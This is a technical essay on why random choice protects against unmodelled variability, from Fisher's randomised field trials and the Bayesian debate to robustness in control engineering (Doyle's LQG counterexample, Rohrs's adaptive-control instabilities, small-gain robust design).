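Experimenters have used random choice against unmodelled variability for about a century. The statistician Ronald Fisher worked on field trials, which might test a fertiliser by spreading it on some plots of land and not others. Yields also differ between plots for many other reasons, such as drainage, shade and last year's crop. An experimenter can allow for the causes he knows about, but Fisher wrote in 1935 (quoted in Icard) that the uncontrolled causes "are always strictly innumerable". The remedy in Fisher (1937), *The Design of Experiments*, is to let chance decide which plot gets which treatment. In a line from the book quoted in Zhao (2022), *Fisher, Statistics, and Randomization*, Fisher writes that this "relieves the experimenter from the anxiety" of considering every possible cause and estimating its size.

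### Eight flats

Suppose a housing company wants to know whether a new thermostat saves fuel. It has eight flats along a corridor, and it fits the new thermostat in flats 1, 3, 5 and 7. Nobody has noticed that the even-numbered flats face north and use 4 units more fuel a week than the others. Even if the new thermostat makes no difference, the company will conclude that it saves 4 units a week. Repeating the trial every winter with the same assignment would give the same wrong answer.

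If the company instead draws four flats at random, it has 70 equally likely selections:

| North-facing flats with the new thermostat | Selections | Error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 | 16 | −2 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +2 |
| 4 | 1 | +4 |

The errors average exactly zero, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimate. The same would hold for any other unlisted cause, because the draw is independent of all of them.

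But the company runs only one trial, so it gets one row of the table. It has a 49% chance of some imbalance, and a 1 in 35 chance that all the north-facing flats end up in the same group. Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues (2019) stress in *Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments with the Gram-Schmidt Walk Design* that randomising does not ensure a small error. In a bigger trial of 800 flats, half of them facing north, the typical error from a random draw falls from about 1.5 to about 0.14, while fitting the device in every odd-numbered flat still gives an error of 4.

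Fisher also wanted a valid test. In his famous example, reprinted in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), a lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter gives her eight cups in random order, four of each kind. If she cannot tell the difference, she has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly. That figure holds even if some cups are warmer or thicker than others, because the experimenter's random source sets the order independently of those differences. The test therefore does not require a model of the tea.

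William Gosset, who published as "Student", thought that randomising wasted information. If one end of a field is more fertile, a random draw may put most of the treated plots there. In 1938 he called it "pedantic" to go ahead with an arrangement one knows is likely to mislead. Fisher had already accepted part of this objection in the 1920s, and recommended restricting the draw to avoid the worst imbalances. A housing company that knows which flats face north can draw two from each side. This method, called blocking, removes the error from that cause, and the draw within each side still protects against causes the company has missed.

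### The Bayesian objection

By the linearity proof, an experimenter with a single prior can always find one assignment that does at least as well as any random draw. The economist Kasy, in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, illustrates this with four units, which could be four flats that used 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of fuel above some baseline last winter. This winter each flat uses the same amount again, plus 1 if it has the new device, plus noise with a variance of 1. The middle column of the table gives the expected squared error of the estimated effect as the experimenter removes randomness step by step:

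| Assignments the draw allows | Expected squared error | Same, with an unlisted cause |
|---|---|---|
| Any with at least one flat in each group | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Two flats in each group | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| One flat from the lower pair and one from the upper pair in each group | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| The two middle flats against the two outer ones | 1.0 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row both groups have the same average fuel use last winter, so only the noise is left. The right-hand column adds to Kasy's example a case where the two middle flats use 3 extra units because of something nobody recorded. The most balanced assignment then becomes the worst, because it always puts those two flats in the same group.

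Kasy acknowledges that some models partly reverse the ranking, and handles this by averaging over many possible relationships between past and present fuel use, using a prior that favours smooth ones. The best assignment then has an expected error of 1.77, against 1.91 for a random draw from all four paired assignments. Drawing at random therefore raises the expected error by about 8% under this broad prior, much less than the 50% in the middle column. Kasy also accepts drawing at random from a set of assignments that are all close to the best.

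Kasy also argues that if units are a random sample and treatment depends only on their recorded characteristics, then treatment is linked to unlisted causes only through those characteristics. This is correct, but when the records are detailed, no two flats have the same recorded characteristics. The analyst therefore can't compare matching flats with different thermostats, and must assume that similar flats behave similarly.

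*Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) quotes Savage's 1961 remark that a naive use of personal probability leads to the conclusion that randomisation is worthless, which "does not sound right; and it is not right". A year later he suggested that randomisation is needed because actual people are imperfect, and perhaps also because an investigation usually concerns more than one person.

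Kadane and colleagues object more firmly to Fisher's test, which compares the result with what might have happened under other random draws. This comparison violates the likelihood principle, which says that the evidence in a result depends only on how probable each hypothesis made that result. On this view, the 69 other orders in which the lady could have received her cups of tea are irrelevant. A Bayesian can therefore reject Fisher's test and still want random assignment for another reason.

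### Sceptical audiences

Savage's second suggestion has proved more productive. Icard describes Kadane and Seidenfeld's distinction between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. A company choosing thermostats for its own flats wants to learn, whereas a manufacturer has to prove something to a regulator, who may look for flaws in any fixed assignment.

Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, model an experimenter who maximises

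λ × (expected payoff under her own prior) + (1 − λ) × (lowest expected payoff under any prior in the audience).

Here λ is the weight she puts on her own opinion and is unrelated to the penalty in the multiplier rule. If λ is at or near 1 and every observation is valuable to her, a fixed assignment is nearly always best. If λ is lower and the trial is large, randomising is better.

One of their examples shows why. Suppose the company uses a fixed rule to choose half its flats for the new thermostat, and counts each flat as a success or a failure. A sceptic believes that in the flats not chosen, the new device would either always succeed or always fail, with equal chances. In all other cases the sceptic expects a success rate of one half. The trial never tests the new device in the flats the sceptic has doubts about, so its results cannot help with the choice of thermostat. By the sceptic's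 reckoning, knowing which device is better would gain the company an eighth of a success per flat on average. If the company draws the flats at random, the sceptic has to name the doubtful half before the draw, and about half of those flats will get the new device.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that in such cases a fixed assignment loses more than (1 − λ)ξ, where ξ measures how much the sceptics' doubts matter. The best random design loses at most 1/√N with N participants. With ξ = 1/8, as in the example, and λ = 1/2, randomising is certain to be better once N exceeds 256. The audience can also represent the experimenter's own doubts, so the result is not only about persuading others. Kasy's article includes a worst-case analysis in which randomising never helps, but there the worst environment is chosen after the draw. Whether a flat faces north or south is settled before anyone draws lots,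 so Banerjee and colleagues' model, in which the environment is fixed first, fits this case better.

The draw has to be independent of the environment, not just look haphazard. Banerjee and colleagues warn against assigning people by time of day or in alphabetical order, because a sceptic can always suspect a cause that follows the same order. In medicine, a doctor who can work out which treatment comes next may also unintentionally choose healthier patients for the new drug. Senn (2014), in *Fisher's game with the devil*, argues that even a Bayesian should accept randomising in some trials where it is important that people don't know who gets which treatment.

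Many experimenters redraw the random assignment until the groups look balanced. Banerjee and colleagues show that if experimenters make K draws and keep the one they like best, the loss is at most 2√(ln K / N), whatever criterion they use to choose. Going from 10 draws to 100 raises this limit by only 41%. But if they redraw until the balance is perfect, very few assignments may qualify, which leaves little randomness. Banerjee and colleagues suggest accepting a fixed share of all assignments, such as the most balanced 5%, so that the experimenter knows how much randomness is left.

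### No design is best against every pattern

A short calculation shows why balance on known causes has a price. Let zᵢ be 1 if flat i has the new thermostat and −1 if it has the old one, and let μᵢ be the average of the flat's fuel use under the two devices. The flat's actual fuel use is μᵢ plus half its treatment effect with the new device, or μᵢ minus half with the old one. With n flats in two equal groups, the difference between the group averages is therefore the true average effect plus an error of

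(2/n) Σᵢ zᵢ μᵢ.

The error is large when the pattern of μ across the flats resembles the pattern of the assignment, as it does when alternate flats face north and alternate flats get the new device. For any n patterns of equal size at right angles to one another, the squared errors add up to the same total under every assignment, by Pythagoras's theorem, because the squares of the zᵢ always add up to n. A design that reduces the squared error for one pattern must therefore increase it for another. Harshaw and colleagues conclude that searching for a design that is best for all possible outcomes is futile.

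With equal groups, the pattern in which all flats are alike gives no error, so the total squared error falls on the other n − 1 patterns. A completely random draw spreads it evenly over them, while a fixed split puts it all on one, so the fixed split's worst case is n − 1 times as bad. In the eight flats, the squared error averages 16/7, or about 2.3, for the random draw, and is 16 for the alternating split. Tossing one coin to decide which of the two fixed groups gets the new device removes bias, because the errors then average zero, but it leaves the squared error at 16. Protecting against unlisted causes takes many more random choices.

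Kallus (2013), in *Optimal A Priori Balance in the Design of Controlled Experiments*, proves that if one assumes nothing about the outcomes, complete randomisation has the smallest worst-case variance of all designs that form equal groups and assign treatments to them at random. He also constructs a case where the usual ways of balancing increase the variance. With 64 units, the variance is 0.063 under complete randomisation, 0.125 when units are matched in pairs, and 4 when the assignment with the most similar group averages is chosen.

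Kallus calls the case contrived, but that judgement already assumes something about which outcomes are plausible. He therefore derives designs from such assumptions. If similar units have similar outcomes, for example, matching in pairs is the best way to choose an assignment. *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design* (2020) adds that the designs that do best in the worst case under these assumptions generally still randomise. It also describes weakening the assumptions as a principled way to trade balance for randomness.

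In the Gram–Schmidt Walk design of Harshaw and colleagues, a number φ between 0 and 1 sets the trade-off between balancing known characteristics and assigning each unit independently. The algorithm adds to each unit's known characteristics an artificial one that no other unit shares, then tries to balance them all across the two groups. The artificial characteristics can't be balanced, so the more weight they have, the closer the assignment comes to a separate coin toss for each unit. All units start halfway between the groups. At each step, the algorithm chooses at random between two opposite shifts of several units. Both shifts disturb the balance as little as possible, and either one moves at least one unit fully into a group. The algorithm sets the probabilities so that the average shift is zero, which makes each unit equally likely to receive either treatment.

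At φ = 1 the known characteristics have no influence on the assignment, and at φ = 0 the design considers only them. For any outcomes, the expected squared error is at most 1/φ times the worst-case value under separate coin tosses. At φ = 0.8 it can be at most 25% above that value, even if the known characteristics turn out to be useless, and precision improves if they predict the outcome well. A low φ makes sense for fuel use, which last winter's bills predict closely, and a high φ for a drug whose effects nobody understands.

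The statisticians Timothy Waite and David Woods have applied similar reasoning to choosing where to take measurements. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to a boiler's fuel use, using measurements at outdoor temperatures of 0, 5 and 10 degrees. If the true curve has narrow spikes at exactly those temperatures, they will pull the fitted line away from the rest of the curve. Narrow spikes can be very tall yet add little to the curve's total departure from a line, so limiting that total doesn't limit the error of the fit. If the engineer shifts all three temperatures by the same random amount, the measurements will usually miss the spikes, and the expected error has a finite limit.

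### Choosing the treatment itself

A trial may not show which treatment is better. Suppose a hospital's standard drug cures 50% of patients. Of 100 patients who took a new drug, 20 recovered, 40 did not, and 40 never came back. The new drug's cure rate in this group is between 20% and 60%, depending on how many of the missing patients recovered. A trial a hundred times larger would leave the same range if the proportions were the same.

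Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, studies several rules for such cases. One is *minimax regret*, where regret is the shortfall from the best action available under the true model, and the agent makes its largest possible regret as small as it can. Call the standard drug a and the new drug b. If a is better, choosing b loses up to 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in the chance of a cure. If b is better, choosing a loses up to 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Write M_a = 0.3 and M_b = 0.1 for these two amounts, and suppose the hospital chooses b with probability δ. Its largest expected regret is

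- δM_a if a is better;
- (1 − δ)M_b if b is better.

Raising δ increases one and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

δ = M_b / (M_a + M_b) = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

The worst regret is then 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Without randomising, the best the hospital can do is always choose a, with a worst regret of 0.1.

Manski shows that minimax regret always requires randomising between two actions when either might be better. The maxmin rule requires it only sometimes. In the drug example, maxmin always selects the standard drug, because its 50% is better than the new drug's worst case of 20%. For the thermostat with two models, low heat can be better by 1 and high heat by 2, so minimax regret selects high heat with probability 2/3, close to the maxmin probability of 0.7.

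Minimax regret has an advantage over maxmin when the choice is whether to run a trial. A maxmin agent that thinks both drugs might always fail sees no point in a trial, because no result could help in that case. That possibility does not affect the choice under minimax regret, since there is nothing to regret if both drugs fail. However, Banerjee and colleagues note that minimax regret can lead to intransitive choices, in which an agent prefers one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

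Manski points out that the mathematics is the same if 0.25 is a share of patients instead of a probability. A hospital with 1,000 patients can give the new drug to 250 of them. If the new drug's cure rate is 20%, the hospital expects 425 cures, compared with 500 if everyone got the old drug. If the rate is 60%, it expects 525, compared with 600 if everyone got the new one. Either way it loses 75 cures, or 0.075 per patient, and this loss does not depend on the luck of a draw. If the hospital instead drew once for everybody, with a one in four chance of the new drug, the average loss at a 20% cure rate would still be 75 cures, but the hospital could lose 300.

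A single patient gets only one of the two drugs. If the new drug is the worse one, the draw leaves the patient either 0.3 worse off or no worse off, and 0.075 is only an average, like the 0.5 for a single coin-flip bet on Ellsberg's second urn. If the hospital divides its patients by picking the 250 at random, and keeps track of them, it has also run a trial and can choose a better share next year.

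Both versions rely on the range of 20% to 60%. Suppose next year's patients take a common painkiller that blocks the new drug, reducing the drug's cure rate to 5%. The hospital that gives the new drug to a quarter of its patients then loses about 0.11 per patient, which is more than the 0.075 it had planned for but much less than the 0.45 it would have lost by giving the drug to everyone.

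## Why noise in the model does not protect against error in the model

The fertility of a field does not depend on which plots an experimenter treats. Control is harder because a controller acts on the same system repeatedly, and whatever its model leaves out may respond to each action. A designer generally cannot allow for such unmodelled dynamics by assuming more random noise in the model, and doing so sometimes makes the controller more fragile.

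### A reactor in one line

Take a chemical reactor that runs away if nobody controls it. Let x(t) be its temperature at minute t, in degrees above the target. Left alone, any deviation grows by 10% a minute. A controller adds or removes heat, u(t), and outside disturbances such as draughts add w(t):

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + m·u(t) + w(t).

The number m is the strength of the heating and cooling equipment. The designer's model has m = 1, so the controller applies u(t) = −1.1x(t). Substituting this gives

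x(t+1) = 1.1(1 − m)x(t) + w(t).

If m really is 1, the first term vanishes and each deviation is just the last disturbance. Draughts twice as strong make the deviations twice as large, and nothing accumulates. If m is 2, the reactor multiplies each deviation by −1.1. One degree too hot becomes 1.1 degrees too cold, then 1.21 degrees too hot, and after 50 minutes the deviation is over 100 degrees, even without another draught. The loop is stable only for m between about 0.09 and 1.91, and it performs poorly long before m reaches the limit. At m = 1.9, the variance of the temperature is about 50 times that of the disturbances.

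So an outside disturbance adds to the error, while an error in the response to control feeds back on itself.

Suppose the designer doubts the model and doubles the assumed variance of w. The expected squared deviation one minute ahead is (1.1x + u)² plus that variance. This sum is lowest at u = −1.1x whatever the variance is, so doubling the variance does not change the controller.

The gap between the model's prediction and the actual temperature is (m − 1)u(t) + w(t). Someone who looks only at the size of this gap could mistake it for a larger w. But the gap depends on the control, unlike the noise in the model. If the designer instead treats m, the strength of the equipment, as uncertain and equally likely to be 1 or 2, the control that minimises the expected squared deviation is u = −0.66x. The reactor then multiplies deviations by 0.44 or −0.22, so it is stable either way. To do this,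 the designer must know that the equipment's strength is the part of the model that might be wrong.

### Doyle's counterexample

In most real systems the sensors show only part of the state. *Linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control is a standard way to design controllers for such systems. It assumes a linear model with Gaussian noise and minimises a quadratic objective, which adds up squared deviations and squared control effort. An LQG controller has two parts. A *Kalman filter* estimates the state by using the model to predict the next measurement, then correcting the estimate in proportion to the prediction error. An optimal *regulator* multiplies the estimated state by fixed numbers to get the control, just as it would if the estimate were exact. If the model is right, designing the two parts separately gives the best possible controller.

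At least in continuous time, a regulator with full information about the state is guaranteed to keep the loop stable even if the control is stronger or weaker than intended. The control can be any strength above half the value calculated from the model, with no upper limit. This guarantee is lost when a Kalman filter estimates the state, as in an LQG controller. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) credits the engineer John Doyle with the first proof, in 1978, that LQG controllers can be arbitrarily fragile.

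Doyle's example has two state variables and one sensor:

- dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
- dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w
- y = x₁ + v

The same disturbance w, with intensity σ, drives both variables. The sensor measures x₁ with noise v of intensity 1. The designer again believes that m = 1 and wants to minimise the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal regulator multiplies the sum of the two estimates by −f, and the optimal filter corrects both estimates at a rate of d times the prediction error, where

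f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

If the true strength is m, the loop can be stable only if

- d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0, and
- 1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

With q = σ = 60, both square roots are 8, so d = f = 10. The first condition then requires m to be above 0.92 and the second below 1.01, and the remaining stability conditions raise the lower limit to 0.93. If the actuator is 2% stronger than in the model, deviations under a controller that is optimal for the model eventually double about every 16 units of time. The same regulator with full state information is stable for every m above 0.2.

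If the designer responds to doubts about the model by raising σ from 60 to 9,600, d becomes 100 and the permitted range for m shrinks to about 0.95 to 1.001. Doyle remarked that engineers had often assumed more driving noise, or given control effort a lower weight, as a rule of thumb for making designs less sensitive. In his example, both changes make the design more sensitive. Assuming no driving noise doesn't solve the problem either, because d cannot fall below 4, which still puts the upper limit for m at 1.025.

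In the model, w pushes x₁ and x₂ equally, so the filter corrects both estimates by the same amount after a surprising measurement. An error in the strength of the control affects x₂ first and reaches x₁ only later, so the corrections are in the wrong proportion. A larger σ makes the corrections stronger without changing that proportion.

### Fictitious noise

Doyle's suggested remedy also used noise. The designer would design the filter for certain "fictitious" noises that need not exist in the real system, giving up some of its accuracy. In *Robustness with observers* (1979), Doyle and Stein developed an adjustment procedure that, in the limit, gives the loop the same stability properties as full-state feedback. Engineers now call this approach *loop transfer recovery*.

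The fictitious noise has to enter the model where the control does. In Doyle's example, this means designing the filter as if w drove only x₂. At a noise intensity of 960, the optimal filter corrects its estimate of x₁ at 10 times the prediction error and its estimate of x₂ at 40 times. With f still equal to 10, the loop is stable for m between about 0.51 and 1.31, and the upper limit rises without bound as the fictitious noise at the control input grows. If the designer instead put noise of intensity 960 into both variables, as in Doyle's original model, the upper limit would be 1.003.

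Such a filter is no longer the best one for the actual noise, and its strong corrections pass more sensor noise to the actuator. Lee and colleagues point out that these drawbacks remain even when a designer has enough data to know the system well. Recovery is also difficult for *nonminimum-phase* systems, many of which first move the wrong way after a command, like an aircraft that sinks briefly when the pilot pulls up. *The LQG/LTR procedure for multivariable feedback control design* (Stein and Athans, 1987) analyses both minimum-phase and nonminimum-phase systems, but its formal procedure for choosing the weights is for minimum-phase systems.

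The method is still in use. Ursu and Toader (2026) describe the fictitious noises as free parameters that a designer can choose to recover the regulator's behaviour. That seems right. The noises do not describe the environment, and they help because the designer has already worked out where the model's error is likely to enter. H-infinity design makes the same knowledge explicit by starting from a bound on that error.

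### An adaptive controller with a neglected lag

If nobody knows the strength of the control in advance, the controller could perhaps learn it. *Adaptive* controllers adjust their own gains while they run, and by the end of the 1970s theorists had proved several such algorithms stable for any values of the unknown parameters. The proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of lags between control and output. (The *plant* is the system under control.) Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated what happens when the plant has small extra lags. In the notation of control engineering, their plant was

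2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The first factor doubles a steady control signal and responds to changes with a lag of one second. The second factor passes steady signals unchanged and settles about 15 times as fast. The designer's model contains only the first factor.

The controller applies u = k_r·r + k_y·y, where r is the command and y is the output. It adjusts both gains using the difference e between the actual output and the output that the designer would like to see:

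dk_r/dt = −r·e and dk_y/dt = −y·e.

If the model were right, k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would make e vanish. The simulations started nearby, at k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, where the loop is stable if the gains stay fixed.

Rohrs and colleagues first tried the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, which oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second. The output and the gains grew steadily, and within 20 seconds the system was violently unstable. At this frequency the modelled part of the plant delays the signal by 86 degrees and the neglected part delays it by another 94, for a total of half a cycle. The output therefore falls when the control rises, and the controller's adjustments increase the error instead of reducing it. A command at 8 radians per second, where the delay is 133 degrees, caused no instability.

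An operator can avoid fast commands, but not disturbances. In another simulation, the command was constant and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t affected the output. The output seemed to settle, but k_y kept drifting, and the system became unstable after several hundred seconds. The disturbance is present in both y and e, and a sine wave multiplied by itself is positive on average, so the adjustment rule keeps pushing k_y down. This would be harmless in the designer's model, because a first-order plant is stable for any negative k_y. The real plant becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17.

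The drift is proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Halving that disturbance makes the system last four times as long, but any disturbance that persists is unsafe, however small. Even a constant disturbance eventually destabilised the system. This is worse than the reactor example, where a disturbance could only add to the error. An outside disturbance cannot make a fixed linear controller unstable, but it can destabilise an adaptive one by changing the gains.

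Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in a 1983 report under the same title that such algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the 1985 article, they softened this position and accepted using the algorithms with a backup controller or another safeguard.

### Replies to Rohrs

In a reply printed directly after the article, Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher on adaptive control, argued that the command caused the problem. To adjust two gains reliably, a controller needs a command that varies enough to distinguish their effects (*persistent excitation*). A constant command determines only one combination of the gains. In the simulated plant, any pair with k_r + k_y = 0.5 gives the right steady output, so 17.5 and −17 fit as well as 1.5 and −1, and a disturbance can push the gains along this line.

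A sinusoidal command that is strong and slow enough prevents the drift. For cases where the operator cannot choose the command, Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, adding a test signal or switching off the adaptation. He summed this up as the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) had also found that excitation plays a major role in these failures.

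The controller's own random source could supply a test signal, but the excitation would have to be mainly at low frequencies. Rohrs and colleagues observed that their destabilising commands already counted as exciting by the usual measure, so meeting that measure is not enough. A fresh coin toss at every instant would spread its power evenly over all frequencies, including those at which the model is wrong. They also warned that, even with enough excitation, the model error a system can tolerate may be extremely small. That warning is fair, but it does not contradict Åström's diagnosis of the drift. Rohrs, Stein and Åström soon wrote a report together, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985).

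Other replies do not need excitation. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, put a hard limit on the gain, with an update rule that slows as the gain approaches the limit and stops there. They prove that all signals then stay bounded for any bounded command, in a simplified system with one adjustable gain and a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's. The limit must be high enough for every plant the designer has in mind and low enough that the neglected dynamics remain harmless. Rohrs's example leaves plenty of room for such a limit, since the ideal k_y is −1 and the danger starts near −17. But bounded signals can still be large, and choosing the limit requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model omits.

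*Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) similarly assumes that the unknown parameters lie in a known bounded set, and proves that an older estimation method then makes deviations die away exponentially and tolerates some unmodelled dynamics, again without excitation. The size of the tolerance matters a lot. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) notes that a general design from 1988 guaranteed only negligible robustness when the parameters were very uncertain.

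*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends such guarantees to nonlinear plants. Its model has ordinary noise and a separate unmodelled term, whose size is at most

δ(1 + size of recent outputs + size of recent controls).

The system stays stable if δ is below some threshold. Unlike a fixed amount of noise, this bound lets the error grow with the control signal, as (m − 1)u does in the reactor. If the model is a neural network, making it larger may reduce the error but can also lower the threshold, so a better fit does not necessarily make the loop safer.

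### How much data a fragile system needs

These adaptive controllers learn while they are in charge of the plant. A designer can also collect data first and compute a fixed controller afterwards. Lee and colleagues ask how much data this takes. They prove a lower bound for any method that turns N recorded runs of a system into a linear controller. With one unknown parameter, and N large enough, the average excess cost over the best controller is at least

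(1/4N) × (sensitivity / information)

for some system very close to the one under study. Sensitivity measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer uses a slightly wrong parameter. Information measures how precisely one run reveals the parameter.

Their first example is a discrete-time relative of Doyle's, in which the strength of the control is unknown. A number σ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. (In Doyle's example, σ measured the driving noise.) When σ is small, the sensitivity is about 2048/σ^1.5 and the information hardly changes. If σ falls by a factor of 100, the designer therefore needs 1,000 times as much data for the same excess cost, although the cost of the best controller barely changes. A better sensor makes the system harder to learn because, when the penalty on control effort is also small, the optimal controller is so aggressive that the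 loop is nearly unstable. Lee and colleagues call the example contrived, but they report similar sensitivity in systems that respond strongly to control in some directions and weakly in others.

In discrete time, the loop remains fragile even when the controller measures the whole state. In one such version of the example, the loop fails if the control is stronger than modelled by a fraction 2√σ, which is 2% at σ = 0.0001. The regulator's guaranteed margins apply only in continuous time, where the controller can react at once.

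Random test signals can greatly help data collection. In another example, raising a sensor setting s increases the sensitivity in proportion to s and reduces the information in proportion to 1/s², so the data requirement grows as s³. Injecting strong random noise into the control during the recorded runs increased the information almost 950-fold, though the requirement still grew as s³. In some systems, a nearly optimal controller with no random test signal yields no information about the unknown parameter, however long it runs. The agent's own randomness then provides information that no calculation on the existing records could.

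Noise protects against error only in parameters that the designer has thought to estimate. In Lee and colleagues' misspecified case, two numbers describe how the control acts on the system. The learner estimates the first from data but assumes the second is 1 + ε, when it is really 1. With enough data, the first estimate is correct, but the learner never revises the second number, so the excess cost stays at roughly ε² times the sensitivity however many runs it records. When σ falls by a factor of 100, the same small error produces about 1,000 times as much excess cost.

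### Reinforcement learning and a neglected time constant

In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm improves a policy by trial and error. *Model-based* methods first fit a model of the system and then compute a policy from it. *Model-free* methods estimate directly how good each action is in each state. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a simulated servo motor, model-free methods were affected more by errors in a model than model-based methods were, even though they do not fit one.

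The controller turns the motor to a commanded angle, using measurements of angle and speed. The motor's main time constant is 1, and it also has a small electrical time constant τ that neither method takes into account. To compare the methods fairly, Svedlund and colleagues started each controller with a high price on control effort and lowered the price until the controller reached the limit of the same safety margins. They then measured the rise time, which is how long the motor takes to get from 10% to 90% of the way to its final angle:

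| Neglected time constant τ | Rise time, model-free | Rise time, model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 54.2 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 | 2.15 |

With no neglected lag, the model-free and model-based controllers were equally fast. A lag of one hundredth of the main time constant, only a tenth of the interval between measurements, made the model-free controller more than 13 times slower and slowed the model-based controller by about 40%. Filtering out fast signals reduced the problem considerably, but the model-free method remained less robust. It could be unstable at both low and high penalties on control effort, with stable settings in between.

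A method without an explicit model still relies on assumptions about the environment. The model-free algorithm treats angle and speed as the complete state, which is false because of the electrical lag. It also repeats its estimates every time it changes the policy, whereas the model-based method fits its model once, and this may explain part of the difference. The comparison uses a simple linear motor and a quadratic cost, so the difference may not be the same size for large neural-network policies.

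Svedlund and colleagues also simulated a 40-tonne electric truck on a hilly road. They fitted a model that left out the slope, and the truck still followed its planned speeds accurately because the feedback controller made up for the hills. The slope acts as an outside disturbance, since it does not depend on how hard the motor works. The lag between the control signal and the motor's torque, however, is part of how the truck responds to control. Their main model left out a one-second lag, and its parameter estimates were still within 0.5% of the true values. With a lag ten times as long, the errors rose to about 10%.

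## Controllers designed for a bounded error in the model

By the mid-1970s control theorists were seeing LQG designs fail on realistic problems. One controller, for a Trident submarine, made the vessel surface unexpectedly in a simulation of moderately rough seas. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, describe how such failures turned the field from optimal performance towards robustness, a shift that Doyle's counterexample soon reinforced. In the resulting approach, the designer sets a bound on the model's error at each frequency, then looks for a controller that copes with every error within that bound.

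### An error with a size but no probabilities

If one feeds a sine wave into a stable linear plant and waits, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and a delay. A complex number can record both, its magnitude giving the amplification and its angle the delay. Let P₀ be the number that the model predicts at some frequency and P the true one. The *multiplicative error* is the relative difference (P − P₀)/P₀. The designer picks a bound W for each frequency and assumes that

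P = P₀(1 + Wδ), with |δ| ≤ 1 at every frequency.

Here δ can be any stable system of that size. The designer assigns it no probability distribution, and so does not treat small values as more likely than large ones.

*Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) lists uncertain parameter values, neglected dynamics and ignored nonlinearities as causes of the errors that the bound is meant to cover. For nonlinear errors, engineers replace the limit at each frequency with a limit on energy, the sum of a signal's squares over time. The error may then change its input signal in any way, as long as the output has no more energy than the input.

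Most models are accurate for slow signals and inaccurate for fast ones, so W normally rises with frequency. In the plant that Rohrs and colleagues used to argue against adaptive control, for example, the neglected lag makes the model wrong by 13% at 1 radian per second, 60% at 5 and 113% at 16.

### The small-gain condition

Let C be the controller's response and L = PC the *loop gain*, the factor by which a signal changes on one trip around the loop. Two functions describe what feedback does:

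- the *sensitivity function* S = 1/(1 + L) is the fraction of an outside disturbance that remains in the output;
- the *complementary sensitivity function* T = L/(1 + L) is the response of the output to a command.

They always add up to 1. A controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequency has S near 0 there, and therefore T near 1.

Suppose the loop is stable when the model is right, with loop gain L₀ and complementary sensitivity T. With the error included,

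1 + L = 1 + L₀(1 + Wδ) = (1 + L₀)(1 + WTδ).

Now let the error grow gradually from zero to its full size. Before the loop can become unstable it has to pass through a point where 1 + L = 0 at some frequency, so that an oscillation sustains itself. The factor 1 + L₀ is not zero, because the nominal loop is stable. So WTδ would have to equal −1, which is impossible for any permitted δ if

|W·T| < 1 at every frequency.

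This is a case of the *small-gain theorem*, by which a loop of stable parts is stable if their gains multiply to less than one. If the model may be 20% wrong at low frequencies, |T| only has to stay below 5 there, which hardly restricts the designer. If it may be 200% wrong at high frequencies, |T| has to stay below 0.5 there, so the controller must respond weakly to fast signals.

Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, notes that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If |W·T| reaches 1 at any frequency, some permitted error destabilises the loop. The condition also applies to plants that are unstable on their own, provided the error doesn't change the number of unstable modes.

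For Rohrs's plant the test is remarkably accurate. Fix the feedback gain k_y, so that nothing adapts, and compare the size of T with the largest size the error allows:

| Frequency (radians per second) | Relative error | Largest size of T allowed | Size of T at k_y = −1 | Size of T at k_y = −17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 7.7 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 60% | 1.7 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 113% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
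| 50 | 107% | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

At the ideal gain of −1, the loop is well within its allowance. At −17, it reaches the limit of its allowance at 16 radians per second, and the real plant becomes unstable at roughly the same gain. A designer who knew only the size of the neglected lag's effect could have found that gain limit without knowing the effect's cause.

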